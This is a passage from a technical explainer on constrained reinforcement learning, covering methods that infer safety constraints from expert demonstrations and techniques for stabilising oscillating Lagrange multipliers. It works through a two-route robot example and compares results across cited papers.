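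They also found that learning slows when the learner and the expert visit the same states, because the cost step then pushes the cost of those states both up and down. The algorithm therefore gives little weight to learner trajectories that a density model rates as similar to the expert's. For both steps they use a penalty method instead of a Lagrangian method, which oscillated in their tests.

### Rules that fit the same recordings

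There are at least three possible explanations for why the expert goes fast in 45% of runs. The expert may be keeping the expected hazard cost at or below 0.09, or following a rule to go fast at most 45% of the time. There may also be no limit, only a penalty for each hazard. Gaurav and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Glazier and colleagues that treats the cost this way, subtracting it from the reward of a noisy expert. With a penalty of 31 per hazard, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2 × 31 = 3.8 and the slow one is worth 4, so the same exponential model predicts that the expert goes fast 45% of the time.

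The three rules make the same predictions until something changes. If the fast route's hazard probability doubles to 0.4, they come apart:

| Inferred rule | Fast share at hazard 0.2 | Fast share at hazard 0.4 | Expected cost at hazard 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard cost at most 0.09 | 45% | 22.5% | 0.09 |
| Fast at most 45% of the time | 45% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Price of 31 per hazard | 45% | 0.2% | 0.001 |

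A robot that has inferred the limit on fast trips now reaches nearly twice the true limit of 0.1, while one that has inferred the penalty for fast trips almost stops using the fast route. More recordings from the original environment would not help, because both rules lead to the same behavior there.

Recordings from different situations would show whether the expert is following a limit or weighing a penalty against the reward. If the fast route's reward rose from 10 to 16, an expert under a limit on either hazards or fast trips would still go fast in 45% of runs, but an expert weighing a penalty would do so in 99.7%. Telling the two limits apart requires recordings made under a different hazard probability. A designer can also rule out one of the limits by restricting what the cost function may depend on. For example, a cost function that can only count hazards cannot express a limit on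 fast trips.

Estimates from 100 recordings also have sampling error. The expert's share of fast trips has a standard error of 0.05, so its 95% confidence interval is about 0.35 to 0.55. The interval for the expert's average cost is about 0.03 to 0.15. At a hazard probability of 0.4, the limit on fast trips therefore produces a true cost between 0.14 and 0.22, and the limit on hazards produces one between 0.03 and 0.15. Choosing the wrong rule is about as harmful as the worst plausible sampling error under the right one, and more recordings reduce only the sampling error.

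The robot can reduce that error without more recordings if it has measured the fast route's hazard on many trips of its own. It can then estimate the expert's cost by multiplying the measured hazard of 0.2 by the expert's share of fast runs, which lowers the standard error from 0.03 to 0.01.

Hard constraints have the same transfer problem. Yang and Sibai report a theorem by Qadri and colleagues for experts who act with maximum entropy or demonstrate several tasks under one constraint. Ideal inference from such experts recovers the failure states along with every state from which no action can prevent an eventual failure in the worst case, because a careful expert avoids those states too.

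For example, a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s², so an expert never gets closer than that at that speed. On a wet road where braking is half as strong, the stopping distance is 50 metres, and a car that keeps only the learned 25 metres will crash. Yang and Sibai can use the inferred set directly because they want a safety filter for the system that produced the demonstrations, and its dynamics are known.

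### Staying inside what experts have shown

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, CoCoRL, permits only behaviour that is safe under every explanation of the kind they consider, so it does not need to choose between explanations. It describes each expert by a list of expected totals, called features, such as time spent speeding or the number of near misses. If every unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features, then any policy whose features are a weighted average of the experts' features is safe, for the same reason that a mixture of safe policies is safe.

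The permitted feature lists make up the convex hull of the experts' lists, a solid with flat faces. Each face corresponds to a linear inequality, which CoCoRL turns into a cost function with a limit. It then gives the resulting CMDP and a new reward to an ordinary constrained learner. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of costs and rewards makes every expert optimal and that policy unsafe.

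Suppose the robot has recordings of the usual expert and another who always goes slow. The features are the expected numbers of fast trips and hazards per run. They are (0.45, 0.09) for the usual expert and (0, 0) for the slow one, and the hull is the line segment between these points. At the original hazard probability, the robot may go fast in up to 45% of runs, so its best return is 6.7. Without the slow expert, the hull would be a single point and the robot could only copy the usual expert.

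If the hazard probability rises to 0.4, a robot that goes fast in a share x of runs has features (x, 0.4x), which lie on the line only at x = 0. CoCoRL therefore sends the robot along the slow route every time, for a return of 4, although going fast in 25% of runs would meet the true limit. If the number of hazards were the only feature, the robot could go fast in 22.5% of runs. It could go fast in 45% of runs if the number of fast trips were the only feature, but this would break the limit because the true cost would no longer be a weighted sum of the features.

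The guarantee requires every demonstration to come from a safe policy, but the experts need not be optimal. Their optimality affects the return the learned policy can achieve. If the experts optimise varied rewards drawn from the same distribution as the new tasks, the hull eventually contains a best safe policy for each new task. This may take many demonstrations, since the number of corners of the true safe set can grow exponentially with the number of features.

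Estimating the features from recordings also requires enough recordings of each expert. For the robot, with two features, two experts and one limit, the bound of Lindner and colleagues requires about 37,000 per expert to keep any excess cost below 0.01 with 95% confidence. This figure leaves out the bound's discount factor.

The transfer experiments used 10 × 10 grids with limits on how often an agent could enter certain cells. CoCoRL stayed safe in the original task, with new goals, and when the random movements present in the demonstrations were removed. Methods that infer a reward instead of a constraint were unsafe in all three settings. An idealised imitator that picked the best of the experts' policies did as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings, but was unsafe in the third, where the transitions changed.

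In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and then drove straight safely. It also stayed safe when the researchers replaced defensive drivers with aggressive ones. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. When the solver found no policy inside a small hull, the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The reward-based methods mostly avoided crashes, which also reduced their reward, but they ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

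### Exploring to find the constraint

An action missing from the demonstrations suggests a constraint only if it would have increased the reward, which depends on where the action leads. Many methods assume a known transition model, or a simulator that can start from any state. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) study a learner that must reach a state before it can observe where actions lead from there.

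Because many cost functions explain the same expert, they estimate the whole set of them instead of picking one. Every member has the form

c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) A_R(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here A_R is how much more reward the action earns than the expert's own behaviour, ζ is a non-negative weight, and V is the expert's expected future cost from a state. The first term makes an action costly if it would have earned more reward than what the expert did. The other terms account for cost that the expert expects to incur anyway, and they are zero under a hard constraint. The transition probabilities P appear in the last sum and also determine A_R, so an error in P distorts the inferred cost in two ways.

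Yue and colleagues bound this error for each state-action pair, and the bound shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. Their first algorithm, BEAR, uses the bound as a reward, so the learner visits pairs where the inferred cost is most uncertain. But BEAR also explores pairs that no good policy would visit. Their second algorithm, PCSE, therefore explores only with policies that could still be optimal, meaning their estimated return is high enough and their estimated cost low enough. PCSE finds these policies by solving a constrained optimization problem with two Lagrange multipliers.

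With S states and A actions, BEAR needs at most about

σ²SA / ((1 − γ)²ε²)

samples, up to logarithmic factors, to predict future costs to within ε. The factor σ grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and is larger when the smallest non-zero reward advantage is small, because slight temptations are hard to detect. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about a million. The bound for PCSE is never higher, and it can be lower when forbidden actions are much more costly than permitted ones.

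In four grid worlds where 5% of actions were random, PCSE needed fewer samples than the other five exploration strategies. In two of the grids, it did not recover all the forbidden cells, because entering the cells it missed would not have increased the reward.

The bounds rely on conditions that a fixed set of recordings does not meet. The learner receives an expert action in every state it visits, as if it could query the expert during learning. Yue and colleagues also assume either a hard constraint or a deterministic expert, and the usual two-route expert satisfies neither. Their formula requires every action the expert takes in a state to have the same expected future cost, which would make the fast and slow routes equally dangerous. Yue and colleagues leave transfer to future work.

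PCSE's exploration isn't safe either. It allows policies whose estimated cost exceeds the limit by up to four times the current error, which starts at 1/(1 − γ). If each step costs at most 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the restriction initially excludes no policies.

### Scoring states instead of recovering a cost

Papadopoulos and Vouros, who developed SCOPIL, drop the cost function in their newer algorithm, SafeQIL. A discriminator estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner's reward for a step is then

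φ(s) r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) log φ(s).

In familiar states, this is close to the task reward. In a state with φ = 0.01, it is about −4.6 plus 1% of the task reward. The penalty is calculated separately for each state, so a run that leaves familiar states can still improve its reward by returning to them.

SafeQIL also lowers the critic's prediction of future reward at an unfamiliar state if it is higher than the prediction at the closest demonstrated state. The published formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so this step is worth checking before implementing it. The rest of the algorithm is ordinary SAC, with no cost limit or Lagrange multiplier.

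Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations with a keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. They trained every method three times and tested it on 40 runs. VICRL infers a probability distribution over constraints, while SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations without a constraint.

| Method (reward / cost) | Point goal | Point circle | Car button | Car push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |
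| SAC, no constraint | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than unconstrained SAC on every task, by 30% to 92%. VICRL, which infers constraints, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently reduces cost compared with such methods. VICRL's cost was lower on the two car tasks partly because it failed badly at them, and SafeQIL did not succeed at them either.

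The averages are also uncertain because each method had only three training runs. SafeQIL's cost of 70.1 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.0. Removing the limit on unfamiliar states lowered the average cost on the point goal task from 34.2 to 29.0, but results varied far more between runs. The human demonstrators incurred no cost, so every method remained far from the demonstrated behaviour. SafeQIL also learns by running its policy, so it may enter unsafe states while training.

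### Imagining what the expert turned down

A learner can avoid that risk by trying out forbidden behaviour only in a model. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) does this with an algorithm called Counterfactual KKT. The algorithm trains a network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state, then looks for small changes to the expert's behaviour that would have increased the reward. If the expert passed up such a change, it presumably would have violated the constraint.

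Part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a constrained optimum through its multipliers. A constraint that is not tight has a multiplier of zero. If a small change to an optimal trajectory would improve the reward, a tight constraint with a positive multiplier must prevent that change. Training adjusts the cost function until the expert's demonstrations come close to satisfying these conditions.

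Because the recordings contain only safe behaviour, the algorithm also generates its own unsafe examples:

1. It takes a short stretch of a recording and adds random noise to the expert's actions.
2. It predicts the outcome with the learned model and adds an estimate of the reward still to come afterwards.
3. It keeps the altered stretch if the total exceeds the prediction for the expert's original actions.
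4. It trains the cost function to give the stretches it keeps a positive average cost, which marks them as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such a stretch must break the constraint at some step, assuming an exact model, an exact estimate of the best safe future reward, and a globally optimal expert. If the stretch were safe, the expert could have followed it, continued optimally and earned more. In practice, an altered stretch may look better because the model is wrong, and a model trained only on an expert's demonstrations is likely to be least accurate away from them. If the expert is imperfect, the algorithm may also label a safe improvement as unsafe.

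The researchers compared the inferred unsafe region with the true one in four two-dimensional mazes, dividing the area of their overlap by their combined area. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also avoids exploration but needs additional recordings that may include unsafe behaviour. When a planner used the inferred maps, the share of time steps that violated the constraint fell in every maze, for example from 17.4% to 4.2% in one with an obstacle. A planner with the true map still violated the constraint in up to 6% of steps, because its controller cut across corners.

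They then tested five simulated robots with ten training runs each. The constraint learner received 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 from policies that might be unsafe. Average violations were between 35% and 97% lower with Counterfactual KKT. On BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot that must stay on one side of a boundary, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps and the return rose slightly. On three of the other robots, safety improved but the return fell.

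Much less data can be enough if the designer already knows the form of the constraint. Using one expert trajectory, a simpler version of the method estimated HalfCheetah's boundary at −2.98 instead of the true −3.0. On BlockedAnt, it erred on the cautious side, estimating −2.05 instead of −3.0. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

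The method needs a known, differentiable reward and applies only to hard constraints. In the two-route example, the expert takes the slow route in 55 runs and the fast route in 45. Switching any slow run to the fast route raises the expected reward, so the algorithm would mark the fast route as forbidden even though the expert sometimes takes it.

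## Why the multiplier oscillates, and how to obtain one safe policy

Once a learner has a cost function, whether an engineer wrote it or an algorithm inferred it from expert demonstrations, it can train with the Lagrangian methods described earlier. But the multiplier and the policy may keep changing in response to each other and never settle, so the final policy may be unsafe even if the policies were safe on average over training.

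Suppose the two-route robot uses dual descent with a step size of η = 100, starts at λ = 5 and measures its expected cost exactly.

| λ | Best route | Expected cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 15 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 25 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 35 | slow | 0 | −10 |
| 25 | fast | 0.2 | +10 |
| 35 | slow | 0 | −10 |

The last two rows then repeat forever. Half of these policies have a cost of 0.2, twice the limit, and the other half have a return of 4, when 7 is achievable within the limit. Only the average of the two achieves a return of 7 at the allowed cost of 0.1. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and deploys the current policy has an even chance of deploying an unsafe one.

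A smaller step size does not help. With η = 1, the multiplier ends up within about 0.1 of 30, but the policy still jumps between the two routes.

### What a mixture of policies guarantees

Many convergence results for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random. The multiplier update explains why the mixture's cost is acceptable. Each update changes λ by at least η(J_C(π_k) − d), since the only exception is the rule that keeps λ from becoming negative. Adding up K updates gives

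average of (J_C(π_k) − d) ≤ (λ_K − λ₀) / (ηK).

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Six of the robot's first ten policies take the fast route, so their mixture has a cost of 0.12. After 100 updates, 51 of the 100 policies take it, and the mixture's cost is 0.102. This average lets safe policies offset unsafe ones, unlike the strong violation that the next section uses.

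*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* points out two practical drawbacks of the mixture. It requires storing every policy, so a run with 500 multiplier updates produces 500 neural networks to store. The constraint also holds only on average over the random choice of policy. If the robot's owner draws one policy and keeps it, the robot may go fast on every trip. Drawing a new policy before each run meets the constraint on average across runs, but someone then has to approve a collection in which half the policies break the limit.

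Averaging the networks' parameters doesn't produce the mixture either. Suppose the robot's probability of going fast is the logistic function of θ, and training alternates between θ = 10 and θ = −5. The mixture goes fast in about 50% of runs. The average parameter is 2.5, which gives a 92% probability of going fast and a cost of 0.18.

### Letting the policy see the multiplier

The switching can also continue after training, controlled by the multiplier. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose this because in some problems the best multiplier gives no information about the best policy. In their example, an agent moves between a hub and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and is rewarded for time at the hub. From the hub it must go to a site, and from a site it can stay or return to the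 hub. The best policy takes each permitted action with probability 1/2 and spends a third of its time in each place. The best value for both multipliers is 1, but at that value every policy scores the same. If both are below 1, the highest-scoring policies spend half their time at the hub, and if one is above 1 and larger than the other, the highest-scoring policy is to stay at that site forever.

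This method adds λ to the state, so that the policy becomes π(a | s, λ). During training, the learner samples many values of λ and learns what to do for each, without updating λ. After deployment, the agent measures its cost over short periods and updates λ after each one. The method resembles Sauté RL, which adds the remaining cost budget to the state, but that budget covers a single run, while λ reflects costs across runs.

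The two-route robot needs to learn only to go fast when λ is at most 30 and slow otherwise. Suppose λ starts at 30 and is updated after every run with η = 10. A run that meets the hazard raises λ by 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9, and any other run lowers it by 1. After a hazard, the robot goes slow until λ is back to 30, which takes up to nine runs. λ never exceeds 39, so by the inequality above the total excess never exceeds 0.9. The robot therefore meets the hazard at most 100 times in 1,000 runs. A robot that picks its route by tossing a fair coin before each run also averages 100 hazards, but with a standard deviation of 9.5, so it exceeds 100 nearly half the time. The cap of 100 depends on having a route with no hazard.

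Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded costs and unbiased cost measurements. The expected long-run return is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the largest difference between the cost of one step and the limit. For the robot, B is 0.9, so the bound on the loss is about 4 at η = 10. This bound is weak, since always going slow loses only 3. However, the robot's actual long-run return is close to 7.

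In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. In the hub example, an ordinary primal-dual method also met its limits on average. But while the augmented policy switches as soon as the multiplier crosses 1, the primal-dual policy had to relearn what to do, so it switched about 8,000 training runs later and accumulated a larger excess in the meantime.

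The method requires that the deployment be long enough for the average to matter and that the agent can measure its own cost throughout. It also never produces a single fixed policy that an engineer could test and approve.

### Smoothing the choice with entropy

Entropy regularisation does produce one. It adds τH(π) to the objective, where H is the entropy of the policy and τ > 0 is the weight of the bonus. For the robot, H = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

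6 − 0.2λ = τ log( x / (1 − x) ), and therefore x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6 − 0.2λ)/τ)).

The best policy now changes gradually with λ instead of jumping. With τ = 1 and the same step size of 100, the run looks like this:

| λ | Probability of going fast | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.199 |
| 14.9 | 0.954 | 0.191 |
| 23.9 | 0.771 | 0.154 |
| 29.4 | 0.532 | 0.106 |
| 30.0 | 0.500 | 0.100 |

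The robot has reached the best policy, and further updates leave it there.

Whether this works depends on τ and η together. Near λ = 30, raising λ by 1 lowers x by 0.05/τ and the expected cost by 0.01/τ. If λ differs from 30 by a small amount e, after the next update it differs by

e (1 − 0.01η/τ).

The error shrinks if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 200τ. At η = 100, τ must be above 0.5. With τ = 1 the bracket is zero, so the convergence in the table is unusually fast. With τ = 0.25 the bracket is −3 and the cycle returns. The multiplier swings between about 25.2 and 34.8, and the robot's probability of going fast alternates between 98% and 2%. Reducing η to 10 would make the multiplier stable at τ = 0.25.

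The bonus rewards randomness in every state, but a problem with one limit needs randomness in at most one state. If two actions in some other state are worth 5 and 4, the learner takes the worse one 27% of the time at τ = 1 and 0.005% of the time at τ = 0.1. A smaller τ brings the policy closer to the true optimum but requires smaller multiplier steps. The bonus need not affect safety, because the multiplier adjusts to it. If the robot's limit were 0.05, the robot would settle at x = 0.25 and meet the limit exactly, with a multiplier of 35.5 instead of 30.

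Sampling noise remains a problem even when the exact update is stable. If the robot estimates its cost from 100 runs, a typical error of 0.03 (one standard error) moves λ by 3 at η = 100, which changes x to 0.35 or 0.65 and the true cost to 0.07 or 0.13. At η = 10, the standard deviation of the true cost falls to about 0.007, but λ takes dozens of updates to rise from 5 to 30.

### Guarantees for the final policy

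A last-iterate guarantee applies to the final policy instead of a mixture. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, proved what they believe to be the first such guarantee with a rate for a method that updates the policy and multiplier together, at the same step size. They add an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier, which changes its update to

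λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_C − d)),

where μ is the weight of the quadratic term. They set μ equal to τ, but it is easier to see what the term does if the two are separate. The factor 1 − ημ pulls λ towards zero, so λ stops changing only when J_C − d = μλ, slightly above the limit. With μ = 0.0001, the robot's cost settles near 0.103. Ding and colleagues remove the excess by training with a lower limit, and prove that the final policy can then meet the original one exactly. Lowering the robot's limit by 0.003 reduces its return by about 0.09, at the shadow price of 30.

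This method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring both the loss of return and the excess cost below ε. For a second method from the same paper, the number of updates grows only logarithmically with 1/ε. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses it to update from the original point. The faster rate assumes that all optimal policies have the same state visitation frequencies and that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. It also depends on problem-specific constants that could make convergence very slow.

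In a small experiment, a standard primal-dual method oscillated and its final policy broke the limit, while both new methods ended within it. A PID-controlled multiplier (explained later in this section) was about as steady as the new methods, but its result was far from optimal. All the methods used a step size of 0.1, which may not have suited the PID controller.

Much of this work makes the assumption about starting states called coverage. If the hazard is a state of its own, coverage would require the two-route robot to start some of its runs there. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, from October 2026, removes the assumption for both dual descent and primal-dual methods. It counts policy gradient evaluations to compare its results with earlier ones, including those for an accelerated form of dual descent by Ying and colleagues (2022), a method for runs of fixed length by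 Müller and colleagues (2024), and an augmented Lagrangian method from May 2026, described below.

| Method | Gradient evaluations for error ε | Increase when ε halves | Coverage assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent (2022) | 1/ε² | 4 times | yes |
| Regularised primal-dual (2023) | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | yes |
| Fixed-length runs (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | no |
| Augmented Lagrangian (May 2026) | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | yes |
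| Dual descent (October 2026) | 1/ε² | 4 times | no |
| Primal-dual (October 2026) | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times | no |
| Primal-dual with a warm start (October 2026) | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times | no |

These figures also leave out logarithms. The entry for the regularised method is open to dispute, because Ding and colleagues state that the method does not need a starting distribution that covers every state.

The new dual descent method keeps both the entropy bonus and the quadratic term, with weights proportional to ε. Without the quadratic term, the bound rises from 1/ε² to 1/ε⁴. When the learner has not quite found the best policy for the current λ, it measures the wrong cost and moves λ by the wrong amount. The quadratic term makes the effect of these errors fade over later updates.

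The primal-dual version takes only one policy step before each change of λ. With the largest step size that the theory allows, this step sets

π(a | s) in proportion to exp( Q(s, a) / τ ),

where Q(s, a) is the expected total of r − λc after action a, including later entropy bonuses, if the learner then follows its current policy. For the two-route robot, nothing follows the choice of route, so one step gives exactly the logistic formula above. The table of convergence from λ = 5 to 30 therefore shows dual descent and the primal-dual method at once.

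In longer tasks, Q depends on the current policy's later choices, so a single update leaves an error. The proof guarantees that each update multiplies this error by at most (1 + γ)/2, apart from the effect of the change in λ. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.995, so halving the error can take about 140 updates, and λ has to move slowly enough to allow for this. A warm start avoids some of the delay by first solving for the best policy at the starting λ. Close to the best policy, each update roughly squares the error. At γ = 0.99, this faster convergence helps only when the logarithms of the action probabilities are already within about 0.01 of their targets.

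With K policy steps per multiplier update and a warm start, the exponent in the bound is 2 + 3/2^K. This is 3.5 for one step, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three, so a few policy steps give most of the benefit of solving the whole problem each time.

The guarantee applies to a policy that the learner trains at the end, with the final multiplier held fixed. Ding and colleagues distinguish this kind of result from their own, which also implies that the policies settle during training. The new method still requires Slater's condition and uses the Slater gap to set the multiplier's range. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities would have to estimate this gap. With one constraint, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, the plain dual descent proof allows a multiplier step of at most 10⁻⁷, so the bounds are more useful for comparing how methods scale than for choosing settings. The experiments used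 small problems, with settings chosen by grid search, and the authors leave large control tasks to future work.

### Gradients are not samples

All the rates in the table count exact gradient evaluations, which require known transition probabilities or unlimited runs. A learner that has only sampled trajectories also needs enough of them to estimate each gradient accurately. Halving the standard error of a cost estimate, for example, takes four times as many runs. If each evaluation takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, a method with 1/ε² evaluations needs about 1/ε⁴ samples, even if the estimation errors don't accumulate.

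Mondal and Aggarwal (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, prove a bound of about 1/ε⁴ on the number of samples, for a policy class with no approximation error. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* lists this figure in its comparison as a count of gradient evaluations, alongside a figure of 1/ε³·⁵. The 1/ε³·⁵ figure leaves out the samples needed for each gradient, so the comparison does not show that Mondal and Aggarwal's method is slower.

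Restricting the policy class adds another error that more training cannot remove. A log-linear policy, for example, computes the logarithms of action probabilities from a weighted sum of features, up to a normalising constant. For such policies, the October 2026 result requires the features to predict Q with an error of order ε⁴ at most, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. This requirement is similar in size to the ε⁸ that Ding and colleagues require, because their figure is for the squared error, although the paper presents its own as an improvement. The newer requirement is stricter in one respect, because it applies to the worst state and action instead of an average.

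### A penalty that curves

Entropy makes the best policy unique by adding curvature to the objective. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add the curvature to the constraint instead. In the signs used here, the learner maximises

J_R(π) − (β/2) max( J_C(π) − d + λ/β, 0 )²,

where β is the weight of the penalty. The gradient is the same as for an ordinary Lagrangian with a price of

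max( 0, λ + β(J_C(π) − d) ),

so the price responds to the policy's current cost before λ has changed.

For the robot with β = 1,000, the best policy is x = 0.5 + (30 − λ)/200. At λ = 5, x is 0.625 and the cost is 0.125. With the ordinary Lagrangian, the robot would take the fast route every time at this λ. The multiplier update of Lu and colleagues then adds (β/2) × 0.025 = 12.5 to λ, which lowers the cost of the next policy to 0.1125. Each further update halves the gap between the cost and the limit. This works without an entropy bonus, so nothing pushes the final policy to be random in other states.

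The policy search is harder, however, because the penalty per unit of cost depends on the policy's own expected cost, so the learner no longer faces an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. A large β also makes the search numerically difficult. Lu and colleagues prove that 1/ε² multiplier updates are enough and that the policy searches bring the total to 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. On Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, they report performance comparable to PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a method that tries to keep each update within the limit. The advantage is therefore more in the guarantee than in the measured results. A later section returns to augmented Lagrangians for limits that no policy can meet.

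### Controlling the multiplier like a thermostat

Practical algorithms usually change the policy gradually instead of solving for the best one, and this produces a smoother kind of oscillation. Suppose the robot changes x at a rate a times the gradient 6 − 0.2λ, and λ at a rate b times the excess 0.2x − 0.1. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ = −0.04ab (x − 0.5),

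where x″ is the acceleration of x. This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so x swings around 0.5 and λ swings around 30. The multiplier lags a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, because it keeps rising until the cost has fallen back to the limit. By then the penalty is at its highest and the policy becomes too cautious.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised the standard update as integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. They added the other two parts of a PID controller, which respond to the current error and to its rate of change. After each batch of runs, the learner:

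1. computes the excess Δ = J_C − d and adds it to a running total I, which cannot fall below zero
2. computes the increase ∂ in cost since the last batch, or zero if the cost fell
3. sets λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

An engineer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D, which are the proportional, integral and derivative gains. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary update. The integral part is still necessary because only it can hold λ at 30 when the cost is steady at the limit.

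With a proportional part, the robot's equation becomes

x″ + 0.04a K_P x′ + 0.04ab (x − 0.5) = 0,

where x′ is the speed at which x changes. The middle term acts as friction, so the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues derive the same kind of term for general problems, and observe that a quadratic penalty on the constraint provides it too. An entropy bonus has a similar effect, with a friction of 4aτ near x = 0.5. But the proportional part works only if the policy changes gradually. A robot that solved for the best route before every update would still choose either x = 0 or x = 1, whatever formula set the multiplier.

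In tests on Safety Gym, the ordinary update caused slow oscillation or overshoot in most environments. The proportional part removed most of it, and the derivative part prevented overshoot when a rising cost approached the limit. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillation but made the penalty fluctuate between extremes, which lowered the return. Across four environments, adding proportional control reduced the total excess cost during training for all values of K_I below 0.1, which leaves more room for error in choosing that gain.

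Like the multiplier, the gains depend on the scale of the reward. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then looked nearly the same when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. They leave a rigorous analysis of the gains to future work, so PID control lacks the last-iterate guarantees above.

### A limit that tightens gradually

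Another control technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates what is pushing a system off course and compensates for it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines ADRC with a moving limit r(t) that starts at the learner's current cost and falls smoothly to d. If the cost starts at a steady 100, d is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the moving limit is 80 after 10 units of time, 40 after 30 and 28 after 50.

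With e for the difference between the cost and the moving limit, the multiplier is

λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + (k_d + ω) e′ + ωk_p ∫e − r″,

where k_p and k_d are gains and ω sets how quickly the learner updates its estimate of the disturbance. This is a PID rule applied to e, apart from the last term. Once the moving limit has reached d, only the way of choosing the gains differs from PID control. The method computes a lower bound on ω from how the measured cost changes during training, which leaves less to tune by hand. In the paper's model of the cost, a higher multiplier pushes the cost up, which is the wrong direction, but the final formula has the correct sign.

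The table shows the share of training that exceeded the limit for three multiplier updates on two driving tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

| Learner and task | Ordinary | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |

ADRC also had the lowest violation rate with two other learning algorithms, though one of them still exceeded the limit 71% of the time on RacecarGoal, compared with 73% with PID. Some of these violations are deliberate, because the moving limit allows a high cost early in training. But the moving limit also accounts for much of the improvement. In a separate test with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing it raised the violation rate from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID. Finished policies did better than policies in training. On a simulated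 swimmer, the violation rates were 12% and 14% with ADRC, and 38% and 28% with PID.

### Where PID control falls short

The evidence for PID control is mixed. Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand and found an improvement in every environment they tested. Zhang and colleagues found that PID lowered the average violation rate for PPO and TRPO on both driving tasks. But with DDPG, another standard learning algorithm, the violation rate on RacecarGoal was 72% with PID and 71% with the ordinary update, and this difference was well within the spread of the results. In a small experiment by Ding and colleagues, PID control prevented oscillation but did not bring the policy close to the optimum.

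In the two-route robot example, once K_P is large enough to stop the oscillation, increasing it further only slows the approach to the limit. The excess cost then shrinks at a rate of about b/K_P, so doubling K_P doubles the time the robot spends above the limit. The gain at which this starts depends on how fast the policy learns, which differs between tasks. An engineer who uses PID control therefore still has to check the finished policy's cost and return, and may have to retune the gains for a new task.

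### A separate multiplier for every state

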